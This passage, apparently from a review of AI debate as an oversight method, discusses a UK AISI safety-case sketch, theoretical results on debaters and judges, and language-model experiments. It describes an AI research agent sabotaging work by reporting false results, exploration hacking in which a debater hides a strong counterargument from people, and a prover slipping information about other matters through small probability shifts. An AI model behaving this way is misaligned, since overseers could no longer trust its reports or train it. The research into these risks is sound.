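A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The 2025 sketch by UK AISI concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacentre without an outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and developers reset the datacentre after each run. The argument rests on four claims:

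1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This error rate doesn't rise much during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Soundness supports only half of the second claim. A theorem about the protocol can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as asking a judge about every leaf. Developers still have to show that those answers are mostly true, which depends on the judges and on whether terms keep the same meaning across subclaims.

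The existence of a small enough estimator supports part of the first claim, and the rest of that claim is about training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that developers can use standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria. UK AISI is more cautious, noting that a computer can efficiently solve such games when all the strategies fit in a table, as they do for the two functions above. A game between neural networks doesn't fit in a table, and its sketch calls this evidence weak.

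UK AISI worries most here about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it wants to keep hidden from people. Training would then appear to have converged even though a better reply was available. The sketch requires evidence that the models aren't giving up large rewards in this way, but UK AISI acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this.

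To support the third claim, developers would keep training the system by debate while it is in use. To support the fourth, they would assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and show that the resulting harm is still tolerable. Research papers leaving the datacentre would get an extra check. The system would debate each paper several times, and developers would use the paper only if it passed every time.

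This last step is poorly suited to prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch was intended for, because repeated debates about one bad paper can all miss the same error.

UK AISI doesn't think that the sketch can support a strong argument for safety yet.

### Debaters who have to learn how the judge decides

In the theorems so far, the debaters can consult the human-judgement oracle or at least predict its answers. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who know only that the judge follows one of a given set of rules. In each round they receive a new question, the prover answers it, the debaters exchange arguments and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells them the correct answer. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the prover gives over $T$ rounds.

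In the first example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the prover can use one of two arguments. If it uses the conclusive one, the judge always gives the correct verdict. If it uses the inconclusive one, the judge agrees with whatever the opponent says. Suppose the opponent always concedes. A prover that starts by picking its answer and argument at random has a one-in-four chance of picking the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. It then wins every round and gets no signal that its answer is wrong, so the expected number of wrong answers over $T$ rounds is at least $T/4$. If the opponent always disagrees with the prover, the expected number is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

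Conceding counts as optimal play in this example if the opponent is judged by its worst-case losses, because a prover with a conclusive argument would beat it in every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided, which they call its regret. The example is a stronger objection to a definition of good play than to ordinary training, which rewards an opponent for winning by contesting weak arguments. But it shows that a prover can keep winning with a wrong answer against an opponent that has no reason to try.

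In a second example, both debaters know the answer to almost every question, but the judge upholds the correct answer against an attack only if the prover picks the right one of two arguments. The debaters can't tell from earlier rounds which argument will work for a new question. Even debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can give wrong answers in half the rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake in total. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperating debaters may be a promising direction. But these debaters share the aim of answering correctly, and overseers use debate because they can't assume that a model has this aim.

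Misjudged rounds can also cause more mistakes in debate than false labels do in ordinary online learning. Let $d$ now be the largest number of mistakes that the best learning strategy makes with a faultless judge. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, $k$ false labels cause roughly $k$ extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, for some sets of judging rules, $k$ wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$, even if the debaters cooperate. The debaters' error rate can therefore stay well above the judge's, however long they train. These results apply to debates in which the judge sees the whole exchange, so they don't measure how quickly debaters could learn recursive debate over a tree.

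### What honest play leaves open

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even if training succeeds and every verdict is correct, the debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. For example, a prover can show that a bridge is unsafe by selecting evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. People reading the debate may then form a belief about maintenance that no one has argued against.

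Holland and colleagues analyse this for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the prover states a probability for each step. The prover can shift each probability by too little for the opponent to object, and so convey information about something other than the question. The information builds up over many steps, while the prover's chance of winning hardly changes. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also object to a steady drift over many steps. That would limit this way of conveying information, but not the prover's choice of evidence in general.

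They didn't study recursive debate, but its prover has similar freedom. The prover chooses how to split each claim and word the subclaims, and in prover-estimator debate it also chooses the path. Theorem 6.2 limits how many of the prover's answers are wrong, but not what else it conveys through the correct ones.

### Experiments with language models

Many debate experiments use a simpler format, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and the judge reads the whole transcript. UK AISI cites several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which such debates helped human or AI judges. It also cites exceptions, in which the debates had fewer rounds or the debaters had less of an information advantage over the judge. These studies test whether hearing both sides helps a judge, but not whether the answer to one leaf is good evidence about a tree that the judge never sees.

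In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. In each experiment, both debaters started from the same small Llama model, which had 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in two others. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge.

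Neither debater clearly improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. With the larger models, the prover's reward remained near zero and the estimator's errors kept fluctuating. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

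Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because good incentives in theory don't become something that models can learn by gradient-based training. The experiment is too far from the theorem to establish this:

| | Theorem 6.2 | The experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's aim | keep the prover's reward low | match the judge models' verdicts on subclaims |
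| Prover | close to its best strategy | at most 20 updates for the smallest model |
| Decompositions | valid and stable | shallow and often incoherent |

The smallest model trained for up to 100 rounds, and the prover learned only in every fifth round. By the usual measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point, it hardly changed, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what debaters would do at equilibrium. Guan and Hou list model size, computing power and shallow trees as likely reasons for the lack of learning. The published results also don't include the models' accuracy on the reading questions.

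The incoherent subclaims are the most useful finding. The theorems assume valid decompositions, but these models couldn't produce them reliably, and nothing in training rewarded coherence directly. Guan and Hou suggest first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then collecting good decompositions, training the estimator on them alone, and only then training both debaters together. They would study obfuscated arguments, which they didn't test, only after all of this works.

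Testing for obfuscation needs experiments designed for it. In the comments under the Brown-Cohen and Irving post, Irving wrote that follow-up studies since the original work had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem, and that he hoped to build datasets to probe it. Beth Barnes, who together with Christiano had reported the problem in 2020, preferred well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She would test whether debate gets the correct answer with very high reliability rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing a significant margin takes many examples, so researchers have to keep each one cheap and shallow, and in a shallow tree an opponent can check every leaf.
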